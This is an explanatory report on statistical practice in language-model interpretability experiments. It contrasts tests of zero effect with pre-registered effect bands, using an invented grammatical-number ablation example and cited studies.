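# Effect bands and tests of zero effect in interpretability experiments

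## What the experiment measures, and what a test, an interval and a band each say

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output, based on the numbers it computes along the way. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which a researcher changes something inside a language model, runs the model again and records how much the output changed. Researchers usually test whether this effect differs from zero. Before seeing any results, some instead set an effect band, a range around zero containing the effects they judge too small to matter scientifically. They then check where the measured effect and its uncertainty lie relative to the band. The two methods can lead to different conclusions from the same data, and neither conclusion means much unless the experiment was able to detect an effect.

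### Activations, components and directions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long, and a stack of layers refines that vector one after another. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. The model uses the last layer's activation to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

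A component is a working part of the network, such as an attention head, which brings information from earlier token positions to later ones, or a neuron in the blocks between the attention layers. A direction is a line through the space of activations. An activation has a value along any direction, just as a point on a map has a distance north and a distance north-east. If singular and plural subjects reliably give different values along some direction, that direction may carry grammatical number.

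Such directions exist in real models. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) traced verb conjugation in BERT, an older language model, to an encoding of this kind. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found one in Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. The outputs of a single attention head in layer 13 separate singular from plural subjects along that direction.

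### Ablation, patching and steering

A direction can separate singular from plural without the model using it, so testing for use requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's activations. Three kinds of intervention are common.

Ablation removes some or all of an activation. The crudest version sets a component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results this way in *Interpretability in the Wild*, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output. They replaced the output with that average instead, which removes what varies between prompts and keeps what is constant. Directional ablation removes only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, such as the sentiment direction in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). If h is the activation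 and d is the direction scaled to length one, the ablated activation is h − (h·d)d, where h·d is the activation's value along d. The part of h at right angles to d is unchanged.

Activation patching replaces one of a model's activations with the activation from another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The model first processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. It then processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", once unchanged and once with a stored activation pasted in. If pasting moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that activation matters for recalling the city. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer patching to ablation in most situations, because ablation disturbs everything an activation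 carries (that the sentence is English, that it concerns a place), while patching between well-chosen prompts isolates one difference. They also warn that the direction of copying matters, because pasting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether they are necessary for it.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction d to the activation h, giving h + αd, where the researcher chooses α. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a direction for grammatical number in English and added it while Gemma 2B processed Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The predicted verb became plural, and subtracting the direction turned plural predictions singular. The outcome depends on α, which Ferrando and Costa-jussà tuned on a separate set of examples. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) instead holds the change to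 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the activation's original length. A steering result shows that a direction can change the output at some α, but not that the model relies on that direction in ordinary use.

### The logit difference

The experimenter also needs a number for the output, usually the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the right answer minus its logit for a chosen wrong one. After "The keys to the cabinet", it would be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Raising e (about 2.72) to the logit difference gives the odds of the right answer over the wrong one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) converts an average difference of about 3.5 into odds of roughly 33 to 1. Wang and colleagues measured a similar mean, 3.56, between the right and wrong names when they gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, 100,000 sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store,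 John gave a drink to". The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

The logit difference avoids problems that accuracy and probability have as measures. With a model that is right 99.3% of the time, an intervention could cut the logit difference substantially and change hardly any of the right answers. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending only on where it started. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises the logits of both candidate answers equally, such as the effect of a component that merely favours verbs. Zhang and Nanda recommend it too, partly because measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

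The logit difference shrinks when the right answer's logit falls or the wrong answer's logit rises, and an intervention that simply damages the model will pull the two logits together. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the individual logits as well.

### The running example

The following experiment is invented, and its numbers are the same each time it appears. A researcher has found a direction in a language model that she believes encodes grammatical number. She writes many prompts in which the next word should be a verb agreeing with the subject. Without ablation, the average logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms is 4.0, which corresponds to odds of about 55 to 1 for the correct form. She then runs every prompt again with the direction ablated.

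The effect on one prompt is the drop in logit difference, which is the clean value minus the ablated value. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe the same kind of before-and-after score for patching in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, and note that researchers usually take large values as evidence that a component contributes to the behaviour. In the invented experiment, the drop varies a good deal across prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.0.

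Before running the experiment, the researcher wrote down an effect band of ±0.20. The half-width, Δ = 0.20, is the smallest effect that would matter to her. It equals 5% of the clean value, a threshold that is a scientific judgement and can't be derived from the data. A drop of that size lowers the logit difference on a typical prompt from 4.0 to 3.8, and the odds from about 55 to 1 to about 45 to 1. The band extends below zero because an ablation can also improve performance. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that make the correct name less likely, so disabling them raises the logit difference.

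### Standard error, confidence interval and p-value

Asiaee (2026) explains in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that the network is deterministic once the input and the intervention are fixed, so the same prompt gives the same drop every time. The randomness comes from the choice of prompts. The researcher wants to know the average drop over all prompts of a certain kind, but she has only a sample of them. Asiaee adds that interpretability experiments usually end in a single number with no measure of uncertainty.

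The standard error measures how far the sample average would typically be from the true average if she drew fresh prompts over and over. For independent prompts, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With a standard deviation of 1.0, 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.10, 400 give 0.05 and 10,000 give 0.01. Near-copies of one sentence are not independent, and for them the formula gives a standard error that is too small. People confuse the standard deviation with the standard error often enough that the reporting checklist in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) includes making clear which one an error bar shows. With 400 prompts, the standard deviation is twenty times the standard error, because adding prompts shrinks the standard error but doesn't change how much the prompts differ.

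A 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to about two above. If 100 prompts give an average drop of 0.15 with a standard error of about 0.1, the interval is roughly −0.05 to 0.35. This can be read loosely as the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) gives the strict meaning, which is that the method produces an interval containing the true value in 95% of repeated studies, provided the researchers follow a fixed plan. The 95% rate no longer holds if they check the results every day and stop when the results look good.

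A test of zero effect produces a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the true effect were exactly zero and the analysis's other assumptions held. For example, an average drop of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.10 is 1.5 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.13. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. With the standard methods, this happens exactly when the 95% interval excludes zero. A reader can therefore tell from the interval whether a result is significant, but can't work out the interval from significance alone.

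Some effects are so large that we don't need a p-value to detect them or a band to see that they matter. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) replaced the activation of a single neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the one it has on a statement of the opposite truth value. Their measure, the sum of the model's logit margins on a true statement and its false partner, fell from 7.78 (standard error 0.11) to 3.67 (standard error 0.05). The fall of 4.11 is more than 25 times 0.16, the sum of the two standard errors and the most its own standard error could be. The choice of analysis matters when the effect is small or absent.

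### Two misreadings

The more common mistake is to take "not significant" to mean "no effect". In the invented case of 100 prompts, the p-value of 0.13 would not justify reporting that ablating the direction did nothing. The interval extended to 0.35, well past the 0.20 that the researcher had said would matter, so an effect large enough to matter remains possible. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), an interpretability study that fixed its own band before the run, explains that such a result is just as compatible with an effect too small for the design to detect. Lincroft and colleagues avoided this mistake when they compared their teaching tool with an established one on 61 non-experts. They did not detect a difference in test scores of the size they had planned for, and they claimed "neither an advantage nor an equivalence".

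The opposite mistake is to take "significant" to mean "important". Suppose the researcher collects 10,000 prompts and finds an average drop of 0.03. The standard error is 0.01, the p-value is about 0.003 and the interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.05. The effect is almost certainly real, but it is less than 1% of the clean logit difference. This problem arises in practice with language models because researchers can easily collect large samples of prompts. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what models can report about their own computation, notes that with its more than eleven thousand paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter gives an interval that excludes chance performance.

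The same averages can lead to both mistakes. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes a hypothetical study in which some participants carry heavy boxes and the experimenters hope that this leaves their mood unchanged. Average mood differs between the groups by 0.32 of a scale point, and the experimenters consider any difference under half a point too small to matter. With 15 people per group, p is 0.42 and the 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the data rule out neither zero nor a meaningful drop in mood. With 200 people per group and the same averages and spreads, p is 0.003 and the 90% interval runs from −0.498 to −0.142. The difference is now significant, but the interval lies just within the half-point limit. Someone reading only the p-values would wrongly conclude that the smaller study shows no effect and that the larger one shows an effect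 that matters.

### Three separate questions

A test of zero effect addresses only whether the effect is nonzero. To decide whether the effect is large enough to matter, researchers compare the confidence interval with the band or run an equivalence test, which is a pair of one-sided tests against the band's two edges. None of these methods shows whether the experiment could have detected the effect. Suppose the researcher's code ablates the direction at the wrong token position, where the model doesn't use it. Ten thousand prompts might then give an average drop of 0.00 and an interval from −0.02 to 0.02, well inside the band, even though nobody has tested the direction at the right position. Ruling out this kind of error requires a sensitivity check, which demonstrates that the experiment registers an effect when one is present.

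## Choosing between a test of zero and a test against a band

Even if the researcher's code ablates the right direction at the right token position, so that the experiment can detect an effect, she still has to decide whether to compare the average drop with zero or with her band. The objection to testing against zero is that an effect of exactly zero is rarely plausible, so rejecting it takes little more than a large sample.

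### Why enough prompts will reject zero

Later layers of a language model use the output of earlier layers as input. A change at one layer would therefore leave the average logit difference exactly the same only if it didn't affect the later layers' computations, or if its effects on different prompts cancelled exactly. Neither is likely for an arbitrary edit to a trained network. For example, ablating a direction unrelated to grammatical number will probably still change the logits of "is" and "are" by slightly different amounts.

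Whether anyone notices depends on the number of prompts. Take a true average drop of 0.01 in the running example. This is a twentieth of the half-width, and it lowers the odds of the correct verb from about 54.6 to 1 to about 54.1 to 1. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For significance at the 5% level, the estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true drop, and 80% of them fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. The true drop must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error for n prompts is 1.0/√n, which gives

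n = (2.80 × 1.0 / 0.01)² = 280² = 78,400.

The same drop is equally unimportant however many prompts are tested, but it is more likely to reach significance with more of them. With 400 prompts it would do so about 5.5% of the time, hardly more often than a true zero would. With 10,000 prompts it would do so about 17% of the time, and with 200,000 over 99% of the time.

A sample of 78,400 prompts is realistic, since Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences. But the calculation assumes independent prompts, and a drop half as large would need four times as many, so some effects will still be too small to detect. The large-sample argument shows that, for small effects, whether a test rejects zero depends heavily on how many prompts the researcher ran, but it doesn't show that every experiment will reject zero.

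### Meehl's paradox

In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that more precise measurement makes theories harder to confirm in physics but easier to confirm in psychology, because the two fields use the same significance test differently. A physical theory usually predicts a number, and physicists test whether the measurement differs from it. Greater precision narrows the range of results that the theory can accommodate. A psychological theory usually predicts only that one group will score higher than another, and psychologists count rejecting the hypothesis of no difference as support for the theory. That hypothesis is almost certainly false from the start, so greater precision makes it easier to reject.

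Meehl showed how weak this support is by imagining that someone draws a theory from one urn and an experiment from another at random, so the theory has no bearing on the experiment. If the true difference is never exactly zero, it will lie in the predicted direction half the time. The probability of a significant result in favour of a worthless theory therefore approaches ½ as experiments become more sensitive. If the true difference were exactly zero, a two-sided test at the 5% level would produce such a result only 2.5% of the time. Meehl compared this to a theory of the weather that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days of the month.

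Meehl's evidence that a hypothesis of zero is almost always false came from more than 55,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota. Among 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, 91% of the pairwise associations were statistically significant. These associations were between traits that people already had. Meehl conceded that his argument is less convincing for true experiments, where he expected smaller departures from zero, but he thought it still held because almost any stimulus slightly affects a person's attention or arousal. An ablation is a true experiment, and it is done on a network rather than a person, so we can't infer from the 91% how often ablations have an effect. We can still expect small effects everywhere in a network because its layers feed into one another.

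In one respect, the problem may be worse in ablation experiments than in Meehl's urn example. Researchers usually predict that ablating a component will lower the logit difference, but general damage to the model tends to lower it too. A prediction based on a mistaken theory of the component could therefore be correct more than half the time.

### Minimum-effect tests

One reply to Meehl is to test against a more credible hypothesis than an effect of exactly zero. Serlin and Lapsley answered him in *Rationality in Psychological Research* (1985) with the good-enough principle, and other psychologists have since called the smallest effect that matters a "good-enough value". In *Testing the hypothesis that treatments have negligible effects* (1999), Murphy and Myors observed that researchers often care whether an effect is negligible rather than whether it is exactly zero. They made the idea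 easier to apply by supplying tables and computing routines for testing for a minimum effect with the F test, a standard test for differences between group averages.

In a minimum-effect test, the null hypothesis includes the band from −Δ to Δ, and the researcher rejects it only if the data show an effect outside the band. In the running example, she would need evidence that ablation lowers the logit difference by more than 0.20. If the true drop is 0.01, extra prompts now make a false success less likely, which removes the problem that Meehl identified. But they don't make the theory precise, and a worthless theory can still pass if arbitrary ablations at that layer often cause drops above 0.20.

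Psychologists have been slow to take up these tests. For *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025) searched the psychological literature in December 2024 and found 42 articles with 288 minimum-effect tests against 60 distinct thresholds. Use had risen steadily since 2019. Researchers had set 44 of the thresholds before the study and 6 afterwards, and didn't make the timing of the rest clear. They gave no justification for 17. For another 15, they relied on effect sizes from earlier studies, which Riesthuis and Cribbie advise against because the size of an earlier effect doesn't show what size would matter. Only 7 of the 30 power analyses were for a minimum-effect test, which needs more data than a test of zero.

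Equivalence tests have fared no better. Riesthuis and Cribbie cite a 2024 review in which only 23 of 122 studies justified their thresholds. They suspect that some researchers ran equivalence tests only after a test of zero was non-significant. Researchers often use a band without justifying it, which is a good reason to take the case for testing zero seriously.

### What a test of zero does well

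Researchers who test against zero don't have to justify the width of a band. Two researchers may disagree about whether the smallest drop that matters is 0.05 or 0.20, but they will get the same p-value from the same data and the same test of zero. They also can't move zero after seeing the results, whereas a researcher who sets a band late can choose a width that favours the result she wants. Patra and Jha note that a task force of the American Statistical Association took a similar position in 2021, affirming that significance tests remain valid tools if researchers apply and interpret them properly.

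A test of zero is a natural choice for screening. Even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and a researcher who wants a shortlist for closer study is unlikely to have a reasoned half-width for each head's band. A false lead only means an extra follow-up experiment. With 100 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.0, the average drop has to reach about 0.20 to be significant, so a test of zero on a sample this small already screens out most tiny effects.

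She does have to allow for the number of tests. If none of the 144 heads had any effect, about 7 would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. She should also expect the estimates on her shortlist to be too high, because heads whose effects are overestimated are more likely to be shortlisted. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of 23,551 randomised trials that found such exaggeration, on average, among the results that researchers most often report as significant. Running the shortlisted heads on new prompts gives a fairer estimate.

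A test of zero also suits questions about the sign of an effect. For the heads in GPT-2 small that work against the correct name, the direction of the effect is interesting even if the effect is slight. The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) endorses Meehl's paradox, and one commenter there makes a general version of this point against Meehl. The commenter argues that psychologists often treat zero as the boundary of a prediction, such as "the correlation is positive". If the true correlation is negative, more data makes the whole interval more likely to fall on the wrong side of zero, so precision does make the test harder to pass.

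I find this convincing only when the effect could plausibly have had the opposite sign, and the commenter adds much the same condition. The argument holds for a head that might either help or suppress the right answer, but it is much weaker for a component whose ablation we would expect to do some damage whatever its role.

Some theories predict exactly zero, and for them a test of zero is as demanding as the physicist's test. Meehl (1990) made this point about strong theories, which a significant result can falsify because they predict numbers. In a model like GPT-2, for example, attention heads read only from the current and earlier token positions, so editing a later position cannot change the prediction at an earlier one. This holds for every prompt, and the network is deterministic, so a single prompt where the earlier output changes by more than rounding error refutes the prediction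 and means the code has a bug. A statistical test is needed when a theory predicts an average of zero, for instance that an ablation harms singular and plural subjects equally. An effect band is wrong for such a theory because it would count small violations as consistent with the theory.

### Random networks and random circuits as the null

Some researchers think interpretability needs more null testing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because their analysis, which was standard at the time, did not correct for the number of tests, some brain regions appeared to respond. The 2025 paper reproduces the problem in an untrained BERT model with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some features of the model's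 activations correlated with the reviewer's sentiment at p < 0.05.

A correction for multiple tests would deal with those weak correlations, but it would not help where a method finds similarly large effects in trained and random networks. For these cases, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with random ones. The researcher applies her method to the trained network and records a score, then randomises the weights B times and applies the method each time. If k of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). The smallest possible p-value is about 0.048 with 20 random networks and about 0.0099 with 100. She can also shuffle the labels, rotate the activations at random or randomise only part of the network, each of which rules out a different explanation.

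The choice of comparison changed the results considerably. One experiment used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, to predict sentiment in 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 random networks. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. They explained about 45% of the variation using only the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before its first layer, and about 38% after those vectors had passed through layers with random weights. The trained model's final layers beat 38%, which was the fair comparison for them. A test against zero would also have counted structure that was present in the input.

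The dead-salmon argument therefore supports null testing, but it is also another reason to distrust tests against exactly zero. A comparison with random networks is also less vulnerable to large samples. Using more sentences measures each network's score more precisely, but the random networks still differ from one another, and the trained network has to stand out from them. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

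It credits an earlier study with coming closest to the practice it recommends. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six circuits, small subnetworks that supposedly carry out a particular task. Two were built into models, and researchers had found the other four in trained transformers. Only one of the five tests had a null hypothesis of exactly zero, which was that removing the circuit leaves no statistical dependence between the remaining network's performance and the full model's. Two others compared the circuit with 100 random circuits. A test of minimality compared the effect of removing one of the circuit's connections with that of removing a randomly added connection.

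The remaining test, which Shi and colleagues call an equivalence test, already contained a tolerance. Its null hypothesis was that the circuit outperforms the full model on between 40% and 60% of inputs. A circuit passes unless the data reject that hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing easier. In an equivalence test as this report uses the term, a researcher must instead reject both edges of the band before calling an effect negligible. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their test misses a real difference. The test also counts wins without measuring their size, so a circuit that did slightly worse than the full model on every input would fail.

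Whether a circuit passed depended on the null hypothesis it was tested against. The two built-in circuits passed the tests of equivalence, independence and minimality. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for choosing the right name failed all three, but it reproduced the full model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits 90% of the model's size. It is therefore very different from a random subnetwork but still far from a complete and minimal account of the task.

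A comparison with random connections can have the same weakness as a test of zero. Another circuit, which completes the documentation of Python functions, passed the minimality test, but Shi and colleagues could remove a few of its connections without harming its performance. The randomly added connections had almost no effect, so even a connection with a slight effect stood out against them.

The same could happen in the running example with a matched random control, which applies the same ablation to a random direction of the same size at the same place. A random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions usually captures very little of an activation, and ablating it may hardly change the output. Suppose 100 random directions all gave average drops between −0.01 and 0.01. A drop of 0.03 for the grammatical-number direction would exceed all of them, with a p-value of 0.0099, but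 still lie well inside the band of ±0.20. Random controls can also help set the width of the band.

### Running both

Patra and Jha treat "an effect exists" and "an effect is negligible" as separate claims that need separate tools. A researcher can check both claims with the same dataset. The invented experiment with 10,000 prompts supports both, since its interval excludes zero and lies inside the band.

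Using only a test of zero can lead to the two misreadings described earlier, one with very large samples and the other with small ones. Using only a band is misleading when the theory predicts exactly zero. A real drop of 0.03 would refute that theory, but a researcher who tested only against the band could call the drop negligible and fail to reject the theory.

A test against a band can also miss a mechanism that is spread across many components. Suppose 30 attention heads each contribute 0.03 to the logit difference. A researcher who ablates them one at a time will correctly find each effect negligible. If the effects add up, ablating all 30 together would lower the logit difference by 0.9, more than a fifth of its clean value. A test of zero with enough prompts would have detected the individual effects, giving her a reason to ablate the heads together. She would still have to run that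 experiment, because the effects may not add up. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that other pathways in a network can compensate for an ablated component.

Even when an effect is significant and lies outside the band, its cause is still uncertain. Ablating the grammatical-number direction might lower the logit difference by more than 0.20 only because any comparable ablation at that layer damages the model. To attribute the drop to grammatical number, the researcher also has to show that the matched random controls produce a smaller drop.

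## Setting the width of the band before seeing outcomes

The researcher in the running example wrote down her half-width of 0.20 before she ran any prompts. If she had waited for the results, she could have picked a width to suit the conclusion she wanted. With 100 prompts, the interval for the average drop ran from −0.05 to 0.35. A band of ±0.40 contains all of it, so she could have called the effect negligible. With 10,000 prompts, the interval ran from 0.01 to 0.05, which fits inside ±0.20 but lies wholly outside ±0.004. With the narrower band, she could have reported an effect large enough to matter. Half-widths of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.004 are 10%, 5% and 0.1% of the clean logit difference, and none of them looks suspicious by itself.

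### What goes wrong when the width comes last

*What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2021) works out the extreme case, in which a researcher always sets the band's half-width slightly beyond whichever end of the interval is further from zero. If the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.5, her band becomes ±0.51. Every interval then fits inside its band, so she calls every effect negligible. When an effect really lies outside the band, an equivalence test should call it negligible at most 5% of the time, but she always does. In the paper's simulations, researchers fit the band to the data only some of the time, and the error rate rises with the correlation between the band and the data.

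Choosing the band's width after seeing the outcomes amounts to choosing the significance level after seeing them. For a given dataset, each half-width has a smallest significance level at which the researcher could call the effect negligible. If 100 prompts give an average drop of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.10, a half-width of 0.35 requires a level of about 2%. A half-width of 0.20 requires about 31%, which few readers would accept if a researcher proposed it openly. A half-width equal to the estimate always requires 50%.

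Campbell and Gustafson quote a European drug-regulation committee that allowed companies to narrow a band after seeing the outcome but not to widen it. If a trial set limits of 0.80 to 1.25 for the ratio between two formulations of a drug and found an interval of 0.90 to 1.15, the committee saw no problem in claiming the narrower range. If the interval was 0.75 to 1.20, the company could not move the lower limit to 0.75. Campbell and Gustafson point out that this rule gives researchers a reason to start with the widest possible band and shrink it to fit the result. They cite an argument by Ng (2003) that shrinking the band doesn't raise the error rate but does produce claims that are hard to repeat. The narrowed band ends almost exactly where the first interval did, so the interval from a second study of the same size will extend past the band about half the time.

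The width of the band must be independent of the data, and a record that it was set beforehand is only the easiest proof of that. Campbell and Gustafson describe a case where regulators accepted a band set late. A trial of an inhaled insulin failed to show that it was better than the comparison drug, and the company had set no band for showing that it was no worse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied its standard limit for insulins, 0.4 percentage points on a measure of long-term blood sugar, and the interval ended within it, at 0.3. By contrast, two trials of the anticlotting drug ximelagatran met a limit of 2 percentage points that the researchers had set in advance, but the FDA's advisers judged that limit too generous. They were also worried about liver damage, and the FDA refused approval.

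Interpretability researchers have no regulator or standard limits to set the width for them. A record of the width, dated before they saw the results, is therefore the best evidence they can offer that the results didn't influence it, though a reader may still think the width is absurd.

### What to fix in advance

The half-width is only one of the choices that can change a verdict. In the invented experiment, the researcher's record could read:

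- Outcome: the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms at the final token.
- Scale: the average drop in logits, without dividing by each prompt's clean value.
- Unit of analysis: the prompt, counting near-copies of a sentence as one.
- Half-width: 0.20.
- Interval level: 95%.
- Verdict rule: negligible if the whole interval lies inside the band, large enough to matter if the whole interval lies outside it, undecided otherwise.
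- Exclusions: prompts on which the model prefers the wrong verb form before any ablation.

The scale matters because a 5% drop in the average logit difference is different from an average drop of 5% per prompt. For example, if two prompts have clean logit differences of 7.0 and 1.0, their average is 4.0. Ablation lowers the first by 0.20 and the second by 0.10, so the average drop is 0.15, inside the band. As percentages of each prompt's clean value, the drops are 2.9% and 10%, which average 6.4%, above the 5% she intended when she chose 0.20.

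The confidence level of the interval can matter as much as the width of the band. Suppose 400 prompts give an average drop of 0.11 with a standard error of 0.05. The 95% interval ends at 0.208 and the 90% interval ends at 0.192, so only the 90% interval fits inside a band from −0.2 to 0.2. Either level is defensible if the researcher commits to it before seeing the outcomes.

The treatment of ties can change a result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) patched groups of 12 neurons in small language models and counted the questions for which two non-overlapping subsets could each flip the model's answer. Exact ties between two answers were frequent because the models ran at low numerical precision. After review, Yavuz stopped counting ties as flips, and the count for one model fell from 4 of 10 to 3 of 10. Yavuz wrote the rules for including questions before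 the first run of that experiment. The model had to answer a question and both of its component questions correctly, with a clean logit difference of at least 1. Setting these rules in advance was safer, because a researcher who decides on exclusions after seeing the individual drops can remove the prompts that count against the verdict she wants.

### Where a half-width can come from

The running example sets its half-width as a share of the clean effect. A share is easy to state and carries over to models whose logits run on different scales, but the same share can correspond to different changes in the odds of the correct verb. In a model with a clean logit difference of 12.0, 5% is 0.60. A drop of 0.60 cuts those odds by 45%, whereas a drop of 0.20 cuts them by 18%.

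Researchers who set the half-width as a share of some quantity also have to choose that quantity. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, ablated blocks of an image classifier and set a half-width of 0.10 percentage points of accuracy. This is 30% of the average damage from ablating one block, which was 0.34 points in the smallest model, but only about 0.12% of that model's clean accuracy of 82.19%. The same band could seem too wide or very strict, depending on which percentage a reader sees.

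A better anchor, where one exists, is the smallest change that would alter a decision. *Second-generation p-values* (Blume, D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues, 2017) uses blood pressure as an example. The dials show even numbers, and doctors would not act on a change of less than 2 mmHg, so the band is ±2 mmHg. Some interpretability experiments involve similar decisions. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) steered language models towards or away from unsafe tool calls, which are requests to run software such as a database query. They accepted a steering strength only if it lowered accuracy on legitimate tool-use tasks by no more than five percentage points. This limit has a clear meaning because it determines what the researchers do next. Most ablation experiments will not lead anyone to prune a component or release a product, but the researcher in the running example can still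 ask what she would do differently. For instance, she can ask whether she would leave the direction out of her account of verb agreement if ablating it caused a drop of less than 0.20.

A theory can also supply the width if it predicts the size of the effect, though few theories in interpretability are that specific. Suppose her theory implies that ablating the direction removes at least 1.0 from the logit difference, a quarter of its clean value. She can then set the half-width to 1.0, and an interval inside ±1.0 would contradict the theory. That result would not show that the direction is unimportant, because a drop of 0.5 could matter for other reasons.

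In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) gives a full account of a tiny transformer trained to follow nested brackets, and set four specific thresholds before the analysis. The first requires the average KL divergence (a standard measure of difference) between the account's output probabilities and the model's to be below 0.0001. McCann chose that value because doubling the test set revealed no new disagreements at that level. The second requires the mean squared error in the model's weights to be below 0.001. The other two require a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and measured effects, one for patching components and one for ablating them. McCann reported that the model missed the first threshold by a factor of 1.74. If McCann had chosen that threshold after seeing the result, 0.0002 would have looked just as natural, and the model would have passed.

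The band should be at least as wide as the run-to-run noise. Blume and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to consider effects smaller than the instrument can detect. Yavuz measured this noise by rerunning 30 subsets per question with a different batch size and without reusing stored computations, neither of which should affect the results. The largest change was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. Yavuz then counted an interaction between two neurons only if it exceeded both 5% of the full group's effect and three times the noise. On the noisiest model, three times the noise is 1.5 logits, over seven times the half-width in the running example.

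Noise should set at most a minimum width for the band, because otherwise a researcher with sloppier measurements would get a wider band and call more effects negligible. Noise in one run also tends to average out over many prompts. The standard error is an even worse choice. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so it could fit inside a band of the same width around zero only if the estimate were exactly zero. Adding prompts wouldn't help, because the band and the interval would shrink together.

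### Bands built from random controls

The remaining source for the band's width is the spread of matched random controls. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering a model towards risk changes both its answers to questionnaires and its choices in gambling-like tasks. They built steering directions by nine methods and tested them on four open-weight chat models. As controls, they also steered each model along eight random directions at the same layers and doses.

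They measured each direction's swing, the difference in output between adding the direction and subtracting it, and divided it by the standard deviation of the random directions' swings for the same model and outcome. A direction passed the control only if its average swing was more than 3.5 of these standard deviations from the random directions' average, on the intended side.

Kocielnik and colleagues compared effects with controls instead of with zero, following earlier evaluations in which a result counts only if it beats a control. Almost any edit shifts the output a little, so a swing that differs from zero doesn't show that the direction has anything to do with risk. Directions built from descriptions of risk-takers or from broad personality profiles beat the control in 31 of 40 questionnaire comparisons but in none of 40 behavioural ones, where their median swings were 0.7 and 0.4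 control standard deviations. Directions built from the model's own choices beat it in all 16 behavioural comparisons, with a median swing of 42.1 control standard deviations.

The width of 3.5 probably comes from Student's t distribution. The plotted band ends at 3.499, the two-sided 1% critical value for seven degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of random directions. With only eight directions, the standard deviation is uncertain. If the random swings follow a normal distribution, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from two-thirds of the estimate to twice it. If the band was set this way, its width does not reflect a judgement about how much risk-taking matters.

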